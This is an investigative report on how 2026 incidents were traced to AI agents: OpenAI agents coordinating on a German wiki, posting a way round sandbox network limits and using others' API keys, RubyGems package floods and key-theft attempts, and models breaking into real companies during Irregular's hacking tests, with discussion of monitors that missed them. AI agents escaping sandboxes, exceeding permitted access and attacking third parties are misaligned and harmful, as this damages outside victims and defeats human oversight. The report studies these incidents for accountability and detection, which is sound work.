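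The history shows agents trying to edit another public wiki on 11 May and first succeeding on DSE wiki on 24 May. At first they posted lists of links. Activity jumped on 16 June, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week, many of them messages to each other.

The agents were working on timed web searches, usually a series of five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds to answer a question it had not seen before. Agents used the wiki to pass on answers so that others could finish in time. The tasks were ordinary lookups, although Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the activity as probably a test of hacking ability.

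Nobody needs statistics looked up under such odd time limits, so the operator was probably training or testing a model, though the researchers could not tell which. A university or a testing company could also have designed such an exercise, so the researchers needed other evidence to identify the organisation.

### Names, addresses and a sudden halt

The agents' names were the most obvious clue. Ars Technica counts 3,700 distinct names the agents gave themselves, and ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that roughly half, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26, suggested a link to OpenAI.

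The names are only weak evidence of who developed the agents. Anyone can type any name into an open wiki, and these agents had impersonated the moderators. Models can also be wrong about who made them. The 1,800 or so OpenAI names don't count as separate pieces of evidence, because an agent that read the wiki could copy the style of the names already there. A false flag seems unlikely, though, since the forger would have had to write thousands of messages on a site that almost nobody visited.

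Network addresses gave firmer evidence of where the agents were running. Of nearly 17,000 agent edits on DSE wiki, about 98.5% came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The researchers report that agents also used addresses from Amazon's and DigitalOcean's clouds and from Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The Azure addresses identify the hosting company, but only Microsoft could say which of its customers had been using them. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, as do a great many other organisations.

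The visitor records also showed OpenAI's fetch tool, ChatGPT-User, reading pages within minutes of agents editing them. According to OpenAI, the tool opens web pages when a person asks ChatGPT or a custom version of it a question, and does not crawl the web automatically. The wiki got about two edits a year, so a visitor who arrived that quickly probably knew about the edit. But the reads point to an OpenAI product, not to OpenAI as the operator, because any ChatGPT user can trigger them. Even the wiki's moderator could have caused some by asking ChatGPT about the strange new pages.

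Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI are better evidence because they point to the organisation itself. The first came on 21 June. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at the company. The number of people may differ from the number of addresses, since one person can use several addresses and an office can share one. Still, a dormant German programming wiki would not normally attract that much attention from an American AI company.

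The agents stopped editing on 22 June, the day after the first of these visits. They had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days, and afterwards edited only on 1 and 2 July. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably found the message board and intervened.

The timing makes it unlikely that the run finished on its own. If it had been equally likely to end on any day in a 30-day period, the chance of its ending one day after the first visit would have been about 3%. The halt points to an organisation with the power to stop the agents, which is not necessarily the one that started them.

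None of this evidence identifies a particular model. The researchers could not see the agents' private reasoning, which OpenAI holds, and their conclusion did not depend on recognising a model's style. Mowshowitz thinks the wiki explains why agents in the Hugging Face case used the prefix "zz". On 19 June, an agent on DSE wiki noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and it made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The habit could have carried over through training, but the order in which the later agents' tool listed messages also gave them a practical reason to use the prefix. The researchers believe the two groups of agents were distinct.

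### Could it have been a customer?

The researchers considered another explanation, that an outside customer was running OpenAI's models on Azure. In that case, the agents could still have given themselves OpenAI names, and their edits would still have come from Microsoft's addresses. The two largest bodies of evidence, thousands of names and thousands of edits, therefore barely help distinguish OpenAI from one of its customers, and the likelihood ratio for each is close to 1.

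The researchers thought it less likely that a customer was running the agents, and their account of June is the main reason to agree. If OpenAI had been running them, it could have traced them to the wiki, sent staff to look and ended the run within a day. If a customer had been running them, the customer would have had to stop at just the right moment, or OpenAI would have had to cut the customer off.

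That last possibility is harder to dismiss. A company that serves a model can suspend an account, and its staff might read the wiki while investigating the abuse. The visits and the halt therefore show that OpenAI had some control over the agents, but not that it operated them. The agents returned briefly on 1 and 2 July, on what Willison notes was a different topic. This fits a new internal run slightly better than a suspended customer, though a customer could have opened another account.

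On 20 June one agent posted a way around its sandbox's network restrictions, using an exception in the rules for Microsoft's storage service. Another replied 14 minutes later that it had worked. At least these two agents were therefore probably working under the same restrictions, which suggests a single operator rather than unconnected customers who happened to find the same wiki. Whoever ran the sandbox could have checked the description against its own settings. A match with OpenAI's settings would have been much stronger evidence than the names, but nobody outside the company could make that comparison.

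From the public evidence, an investigator could reasonably have been very confident that OpenAI was involved and fairly confident that it operated the agents. Ars Technica reports that the researchers treated the agents' origin as an educated guess. Only OpenAI's statement removed the remaining doubt.

### What OpenAI confirmed

On Saturday 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged on X that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it was "past time" for standards for sharing such incidents and that it was working with dozens of government agencies around the world.

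OpenAI's confirmation established whose agents they were but left out much of what investigators would want to know. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company did not say when it discovered the activity or how much it knew.

OpenAI said it had stayed silent because it considered the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. Separately, a spokesperson said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have appeared in any report on that intrusion.

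The researchers agree that the incidents involved different groups of agents, which supports the spokesperson's point. But OpenAI's August report also covered activity in May that the company considered unconnected to the July intrusion. That activity was a more natural inclusion than the wiki because it took place on Hugging Face's own site, but including it shows that OpenAI did not limit its report to the agents responsible for the break-in. The wiki would also have been relevant because, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a separate group of agents was already using a message board to share ways around its sandbox.

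Von Arx goes further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, where she doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is hard to establish. Publicity might have pushed the company to tighten its controls, but if its staff visited the wiki in June, OpenAI already had the information it needed to tighten them.

In Reuters' original story, which Willison quotes, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and had kept it quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan reports that unnamed employees also described pressure from executives to keep quiet, which OpenAI's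 denial does not cover.

The visits to the wiki took place about eleven weeks before the story, which is longer than "weeks ago" suggests. Both accounts could be right if engineers found the message board in June and senior officials heard about it later. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date it first linked the posts to its own agents.

### The letter to Congress

Members of Congress had been asking OpenAI for more information before the wiki story broke. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of them in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures. Representative Pat Ryan later said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the one involving Hugging Face, and that it had refused to answer.

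OpenAI replied on 31 August without mentioning the wiki. Mowshowitz argues that question 13 in the letter clearly covered it, and calls the reply a cover-up. Two days before the researchers' report, Representative Casar had complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company had met the standard of transparency the members had asked for, though both had supplied some information.

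Willison finds the idea of a cover-up puzzling because the evidence was on public websites. Trying to hide the incident would seem foolish, but it is still possible. The posts had been public for more than three months before the researchers drew attention to them, and OpenAI might have hoped that nobody would look.

The omission could also be innocent, since OpenAI may have considered unwanted posts on an almost abandoned wiki too different from the theft of credentials and private code to count as a similar case. This explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had given it to Congress at the time. Ryan's complaint is also about a refusal to answer, which is different from a false answer.

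The evidence best supports a narrower charge than Mowshowitz's. OpenAI very probably knew about the wiki when it wrote to Congress, and it left the incident out after members had asked about similar ones. It is unclear whether anyone did this to mislead them, because the company's internal discussions remain private.

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 31 August, OpenAI was telling one government about the incident while leaving it out of its reply to another. If it arrived after the researchers published, it shows only that OpenAI responded to the publicity. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, publicly asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

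### More websites

Within hours of the researchers' report, others began finding more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September. The original researchers added ten sites to their report.

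Nolan (2026) describes several of the finds in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July, mostly to leave each other helpful links. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.

Another discovery came closer to an intrusion. Researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had searched the web for exposed API keys, passcodes that let software use an online service, and had used them to get crime statistics from an FBI website. The statistics were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had bypassed limits on automated access rather than broken into a private database. But the agents still used other people's credentials without permission.

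DeGraff also linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, where agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times. The requests contained the agents' crime-data queries and one user's access key, and the university's public statistics page recorded all of it. As on the German wiki, outsiders could follow the agents because a website had published records that most sites keep private.

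OpenAI's confirmation about the German wiki makes these links more plausible but does not establish them. A shared name or phrase can connect a new site to the agents on DSE wiki, which OpenAI has said were its own. If that connection is wrong, OpenAI's statement is not evidence about the new site. Names and phrases also became easy to copy once the researchers had published them, so posts dated before 4 September, such as those on the chemistry wiki, are much better evidence than later ones.

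Axios reports that most of the new sites had only a handful of posts, that much of the activity had no independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company. Nolan's text is more cautious than the headline, describing agents "seemingly built by OpenAI". By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, although Reuters' summary of its statement mentions wiki sites in the plural.

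OpenAI published its promised framework the following week, with reports on six incidents. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one of the six, agents that were supposed to use only files on their own machines uploaded those files to public websites for other agents to read. This resembles what the volunteers had been finding, which makes their suspicions more credible, but it does not show that the same agents were involved. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which incidents outsiders can compare with their own evidence.

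## RubyGems: an attack traced to OpenAI four months later

RubyGems is the public registry where programmers publish and download Ruby code packages, called gems. On 11 and 12 May 2026, two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, new accounts uploaded more than 2,000 junk packages to it. Security firms examined the packages at the time, but nobody seems to have publicly connected them with an AI developer. On 11 September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to agents running inside OpenAI. A week earlier, the same three researchers and a colleague had exposed the agents on the German wiki.

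There was less evidence for RubyGems than for the wiki, which had published its visitors' network addresses. The RubyGems evidence consisted only of the packages themselves and conversations with the people who run the registry and RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for gems. The attribution therefore depends on what the agents wrote and how closely it resembles what other agents had done on the wiki.

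### What analysts saw in May

On 11 May, the security firm Mend.io's monitoring system flagged more than 120 new packages. According to the firm's account, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and belongs to RubyGems' security team, removed them and began fixing a flaw that let one party open accounts in bulk. Before the fix was ready, the intruder used the flaw to open thousands more accounts. RubyGems closed registration on 12 May and reopened it on 16 May.

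Estimates of the flood's size differ widely. Mend.io counted tens of thousands of packages, some of them empty. Kitts and colleagues attribute more than 2,000 to the agents, and RubyGems had removed more than 500 malicious ones by 13 May. These figures may not measure the same thing. But if Mend.io's count is right, the September attribution doesn't cover most of the flood, and somebody else could have sent part of it.

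Observers also disagreed about the target. Mensfeld had posted that the packages were "mostly targeting us". Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* describes an attempt to steal data from the registry's engineers. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* names Mend.io as the main target, probably because Mensfeld works there.

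The campaign got its name, GemStuffer, on 13 May. In *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, Edwards (2026) analysed 155 packages and versions for the security firm Socket. The packages' scripts fetched pages from the websites of three London councils (Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark), packed them into new gems and published the gems on RubyGems, where anyone could download them. The pages held committee calendars, agendas and similar documents that the councils had already made public online.

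Edwards suggested four explanations: spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how far someone could abuse a registry. The Hacker News' *RubyGems to Exfiltrate* (2026) called the goal unclear because the information was public.

### How a missing motive misled them

The analysts did the technical attribution well, and within two days they knew what the scripts did, which sites they contacted and which keys they used to publish. They got the operational attribution (the kind of actor and its purpose) wrong because they assumed that an intruder who takes this much trouble must want something valuable.

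Council calendars are not valuable to a thief, so Edwards and Mend.io looked for a hidden purpose. Edwards thought the attacker might be using the council sites to show they could attack government systems. Mend.io considered reconnaissance, preparation for a later campaign and misdirection, and concluded from the consistent choice of targets that "Someone planned this."

OpenAI gave the Wall Street Journal a much simpler explanation in September. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the agents had used RubyGems as a makeshift browser because they were not supposed to have web access. They uploaded packages containing scripts, which RubyDoc.info ran while building the documentation. The scripts then fetched the council calendar pages, which the agents were in fact trying to read.

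Anyone with ordinary web access can open Lambeth's committee calendar in a browser, so publishing a software package to retrieve it makes sense only for someone who can reach a package registry but not the rest of the web. That describes an agent in a sandbox like those in the Hugging Face case. An analyst could have inferred this in May, although few people then had reason to think of it. Edwards came closest, suggesting an automated scraper.

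The code also looked like the work of a skilled person. Edwards took one choice of file-writing command as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", and the correct handling of file permissions as a sign that the author had tested the technique. A language model could have learned both from other people's Ruby code. Edwards also interpreted the three publishing keys as compartmentalisation, meant to keep the campaign going if RubyGems cancelled one. Separate agents that had each opened an account would have left the same pattern without any plan.

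Other details are unusual for an experienced criminal. The scripts contained their publishing keys in plain text, and some had names such as "evil.rb" and "hack.rb". *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) quotes a comment in which an agent described its own code as "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs via rubydoc.info worker". Someone trying to avoid detection would be unlikely to write such a comment, or to use the "_c2" labels found in the Hugging Face case.

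Edwards mistakenly assumed that something had planted the scripts on victims' machines and advised companies to search for it. Yet the warning signs Edwards listed included "yardload.rb" and folders beginning "rubydocran", which in hindsight point to the documentation site.

### What the September report adds

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher who had been looking for more traces of the wiki agents, first noticed that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues then argued that OpenAI was responsible, citing the code's style, the names in the packages and the resemblance to the wiki.

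Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which classified them as 100% AI-generated. That figure does not mean the detector was certain to be right. Even a correct result would show only that a model wrote the code, which is modest evidence of an autonomous agent because human criminals also use models to write code. It is no evidence about the developer, as Kitts and colleagues acknowledge, because code from any company's model could have been classified the same way.

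The names point more directly to OpenAI. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed the contact address openaixyz65947@gmail.com. Coincidence can explain an occasional match, such as "fooaid503724d", but not hundreds of names that begin with "oai". The email address makes it fairly clear that "oai" stood for OpenAI.

Self-identification is still ambiguous evidence. An agent might naturally tag its packages so that it could find them again, and a model that knows who trained it might use its developer's initials. But as with the names on the wiki, the same initials might come from a customer's agents, a forger, or a model that was wrong about its origin.

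The number of names also overstates how much evidence they provide. Five of them combine "chatoaitest" with the name of a version-control program and a ten-digit number. If the numbers are Unix timestamps, they all fall within 33 seconds of each other, shortly before 02:25 UTC on 12 May. Other names change one letter in alphabetical order, from "oaibx" and "oaicx" to "oaikx", and add random digits. A few agents, or even one, could have chosen the tag and then generated hundreds of names from it.

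Two package names, "zz-oai-test12" and "zzproxyoaiabc431848", start with the "zz" that OpenAI's agents later used on their internal message board. Both come before the packages stamped 12 May in the researchers' list, which seems to follow the order of upload. If it does, the habit of using "zz" is older than the wiki episode of 19 June that Mowshowitz took as its origin. Programmers also use "zz" for throwaway files, so the prefix adds little to the case against OpenAI.

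Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence, and he is clearly right about the packages uploaded in June. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the June agents sought 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki. Two unrelated groups would be very unlikely to seek the same 49 files out of the enormous number on the web. The June packages appeared on the 18th, during the busiest week on the wiki, which suggests that both groups were working on the same set of tasks.

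But there were only 83 packages in June. The flood in May targeted different files, mostly from British local government, though Kitts and colleagues describe them as very similar in character. They also point to shared methods. The text "r.jina.ai" appears in 1,397 packages. It is the address of a public service that converts web pages to plain text, which the wiki agents used heavily. Many packages also mention example.com, which the wiki agents used to test whether they could post. Neither habit is rare, since the conversion service is useful to any language model that needs to read web pages, and example.com exists for use in examples.

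The timing adds some support. Agents made their first known attempt to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the day the flood began, and the first post on the message board inside OpenAI's Artifactory server dates from 12 May.

### How the second attribution depends on the first

The 49 shared files connect the June packages to the wiki agents, and they lead to OpenAI only because the company had already acknowledged those agents. If the researchers had found the packages in August, they could have shown only that two unidentified groups were probably related.

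Attributing the May flood to OpenAI takes one more step than attributing the June packages. The May packages resemble the June ones in their methods and in the choice of RubyGems, and the June packages share files with the wiki. Each step adds some uncertainty. To use invented numbers, if one were 90% sure that the same operator was behind May and June, and 95% sure that the June packages came from the operator of the wiki agents, one could be about 86% sure from these links alone that this operator was also behind May. The "oai" names are separate evidence pointing to OpenAI, so they offset some of this uncertainty.

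The reasoning may also be circular, because Wiedermann-Möller had been searching for sites that resembled the wiki, and someone who searches the web for a resemblance will usually find one. This is less of a problem for shared files than for shared names, since a search for "oai" would not by itself turn up packages that sought the same 49 documents.

### A worked example

Likelihood ratios can show which clues matter most. **All the numbers here are illustrative guesses.** Suppose there are only three explanations: OpenAI's internal agents, a customer's agents running on an OpenAI model, and a person imitating OpenAI's agents. The customer explanation starts at 60% because OpenAI has many customers. Internal agents get 30%, partly because OpenAI has acknowledged that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion emerged in its research environment more than two months before that incident,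 around the time of the flood.

| | OpenAI's internal agents | A customer's agents | A person imitating OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the detector's verdict | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of the "oai" names | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of the overlap with the wiki agents | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| **Probability after all the clues** | **96%** | **3%** | **1%** |

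Each number in the last row is the product of the four numbers above it, divided by the sum of the products for all three columns. The products are 0.0405, 0.00108 and 0.00054.

The detector's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 between OpenAI and a customer, so it doesn't distinguish them. The names favour OpenAI over a customer by a ratio of 3, but they favour the imitator even more. After both are counted, the probability of internal agents is only 43%, and that of the imitator has risen from 7% to 29%. Almost all the remaining change in probability comes from the overlap with the wiki, which favours internal agents over a customer's agents by a ratio of 25.

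If the investigator suspects that the names are a false flag and leaves them out, the probability that internal agents were responsible falls only from 96% to 92%. It falls much further if whoever planted the names could also have copied the wiki agents' tasks and methods. Raising the imitator's chance of producing the overlap from 1% to 50% lowers the probability for internal agents to 59% and puts the imitator at 39%.

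The dates are strong evidence against such an imitator. The agents did not manage to edit the wiki until after the flood, so in early May it contained nothing to copy.

The clues may also not be independent. The model's tendencies might have led a customer's agents to use both "oai" and the same page-reading service. If this raises the customer's chance of producing the overlap from 2% to 25%, the probability that internal agents were responsible falls to 74%, and the probability that the customer was responsible rises to 25%. The May flood on its own is closer to this case, because its overlap consists of methods and types of document, and identical files appear only in June.

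If the imitator could copy the tasks and the customer's clues are linked as well, internal agents end up at exactly 50%.

Counting related clues separately causes a much larger error in the other direction. If an analyst treated just ten of the "oai" names as independent, the ratio of 3 between internal agents and a customer's agents would become 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. Five names produced within 33 seconds are clearly not independent.

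The example also omits some explanations, such as another developer's model that misidentified itself as OpenAI's. Anyone who takes that explanation seriously would need to add a column for it.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI's response established more about who was responsible than the packages could. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, quotes a statement in which the company said that "our agents" had used RubyGems to reach the internet and to carry out "benign tasks and retrieve public information". The company said it would continue to investigate as part of a wider review of what its agents had done during training and evaluation. The reference to training and evaluation is the clearest sign that these were internal agents and not a customer's.

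The statement is narrower than the researchers' report. It gives no dates or number of packages and does not name a model. It also leaves out the most serious allegations, that the agents ran code on RubyDoc.info's servers and tried to steal other users' keys. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied these allegations in the statement, so it would be wrong to describe the whole report as confirmed.

*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports both the alleged key theft and OpenAI's description of the tasks as benign. Both can be true, because "benign" describes what OpenAI asked the agents to do, and an agent asked to find a committee calendar can still try to steal a password to get it. Even if the tasks were benign, RubyGems had to close registration for four days.

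Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison sees two possibilities, both bad: either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. OpenAI may also have found some of the activity without connecting it to the flood, as happened with its own agents in July. That would be a less damning version of Willison's first possibility, but still not reassuring.

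Public clues were easy to find. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of software threats, listed a package called "oaifetchgemugkejy" as malicious on 7 July. The name begins with "oai", a possible abbreviation of OpenAI. OpenAI would have been better placed than anyone else to question that prefix, and its own records might have shown whether its agents had uploaded the package.

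### Did the agents steal any keys?

The researchers' most serious finding was a flaw in how RubyGems handled API keys, the credentials that let users publish gems. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) explains that when someone signed in with older software, the registry's delivery network could store that person's key for up to an hour and give it to the next person who signed in through the same server. Someone without an account could also have obtained the stored key by requesting it repeatedly.

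The agents tried to exploit this flaw on 12 May. Deutscher counts at least six attempts and says it is unclear whether any succeeded. RubyGems first learned of the flaw on 6 July, when Luke Marshall of Truffle Security reported it. The registry deployed a fix on 9 July, then cancelled every key of the affected type and disclosed the problem on 23 July.

Knowledge of a previously unknown flaw usually suggests a capable, well-funded attacker. Here it would again have misled an analyst about the attack's purpose, because the intruder apparently found the flaw while trying to look up council documents.

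RubyGems found no sign of key misuse in its access logs, and no user had reported any. Kitts and colleagues say the registry's team told them the same after extensive reviews, but that they cannot rule out a theft entirely. The registry acknowledges that its logs cover only a recent period, while the flaw may have existed for about nine years. The system also records everything done with a stolen key under the owner's name, so only the network address and the software making the request might reveal a thief.

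The clean logs are therefore only weak evidence that the agents failed. If the July review no longer had complete records for 12 May, it would probably have found nothing either way. The agents could have done only limited damage, since nobody can alter a version of a gem once it is published. But a thief could still have released a new version under the owner's name or added another owner to the account, and the registry asked users to check for both.

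Missing records were a problem again in November. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) describes a separate flaw, fixed on 4 November, that could have let anyone with a publishing key run code on the registry. It draws no connection to OpenAI's agents. The maintainers examined 29,100 gems published between 5 October and 4 November and found no sign of an attack, but their logs did not go back far enough to rule out earlier ones. The agents had publishing keys in May, and RubyGems may never know whether they tried this flaw too.

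## Anthropic, Meta and Irregular: intrusions found in the developers' own records

Outsiders exposed OpenAI's agents on the German wiki and RubyGems, but Anthropic found its own cases before any outsider did. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching old test records for similar intrusions by Claude. By the next day it had identified break-ins at three organisations.

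All three were connected with Irregular, a security firm that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. By 5 August, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems during Irregular's tests. None of the three developers named a victim.

### What each developer disclosed

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three that went wrong. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet.

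Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company. In four runs it could not reach the simulated target and attacked a real company whose web address used the same name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.

In its test environment, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI removed the package, 15 real systems ran it. One was a scanner that a security company used to check packages for malware. The model stole credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

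An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months or more. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

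OpenAI (2026) published its statement on 4 August. Irregular had told the company on 29 July that a model had exploited a basic flaw in a real website, again because the site shared its name with a fictional target. The model had also found and used credentials to operate the site. The affected parties had received notice by then, but OpenAI does not say when, or whether they had already detected the intrusion.

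Meta disclosed the least. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that Meta did not say which model it was. The name Muse Spark 1.1 comes from unnamed sources in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, one of whom said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

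WUWM (2026) reported that Meta would not give further details of what the model had done. In a letter dated 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company for a timeline and the date it had notified victims.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | Not specified | Not specified; Muse Spark 1.1 in press reports |
| How the developer learned of it | Its own search of test records | Irregular told it | Not stated |
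| Had the victim noticed? | No, in the two cases where Anthropic had an answer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time from intrusion to notice | About three months or more for the earliest | Not stated | Not stated |
| Victim named? | No | No | No |

### Working back from the model to the victim

Each test run leaves a transcript, and a developer searching its own records knows which model produced it. The developer has to work out whether the run harmed anyone, and if so whom, whereas a victim starts with evidence of harm and has to work out who was responsible.

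Anthropic first selected 141,006 runs to read, in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It then had to separate real systems from simulated ones, which is hard because test designers fill their simulations with realistic companies, documents and addresses. Finally, it had to identify the organisation behind a web address or a stolen password and get someone there to reply.

The last step was probably easiest for the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, because the model had targeted it by name. The research model's victim was running its application in a cloud account, so the application's address may have identified only the hosting company. In the PyPI case, the model had not chosen a victim. Anthropic gave PyPI the technical details, but it describes the owner of only one of the 15 systems that ran the package and does not say in the July report whether it had found the owners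 of the other 14.

Outsiders cannot easily check this kind of attribution, because only the developer, the tester and the victim can compare records, and the public does not know who the victims are. Anthropic later released the transcript of the PyPI attack, which lets other researchers study what the model did, but it withheld the rest to protect the organisations involved. That precaution is reasonable, since a company that a model broke into using basic techniques may still be vulnerable.

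### What a search can miss

In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, which had helped review the Hugging Face case, when it discovered that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth intrusion, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic reported the intrusion on 9 September and dated it to January 2026, so it had gone undetected for at least six months.

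Anthropic says the first search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search also began with runs in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, which was a weakness because the intrusions had happened when people were wrong about which test machines could reach the internet.

The second search was much wider, covering roughly 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

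The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. Anthropic would have stronger evidence if it had tested the search on intrusions that the search's designers did not know about.

Serious cases were also very rare. The three incidents in the July report involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's earlier security work had overlooked tests, especially those involving outside firms, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the sample's size, but a 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs.

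Checking every transcript can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a hypothetical monitor catches every real intrusion but wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Searching the 141,006 runs would produce about 1,410 false alarms and six true ones. Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that hacking tests worsen the problem because ordinary monitoring tools treat most of the model's assigned work as an attack. The firm adds that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

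Irregular is right that commands alone are poor evidence here, because the same password guess is legitimate against a simulated server and an intrusion against a real one. The destination of the traffic is a much simpler clue, because if a test is supposed to have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address is a warning, whatever the model was doing. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner.

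The intrusions in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for months, but the UK's AI Security Institute detected similar activity within days, even though it had deliberately given its agents internet access. It began a test on 25 July, and on 28 July its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, one of whose models was involved, the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The institute then identified 19 separate events.

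A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its July cases, new ones designed to block dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and on that basis the monitors classified its actions as causing no real harm.

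Some runs may have left no record to search. Anthropic writes that it "generally" stores transcripts of benchmark tests, which allows for exceptions, and an outside tester may hold records that the developer never sees. METR reported in October that OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents also had gaps, and a developer cannot disclose an intrusion it has not detected.

### How Anthropic's account changed

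Anthropic published its first account of the incidents a week after it began searching its records. It described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said the models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

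The change came partly from rerunning the models. Researchers returned a model to some point in its transcript, altered the evidence, and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

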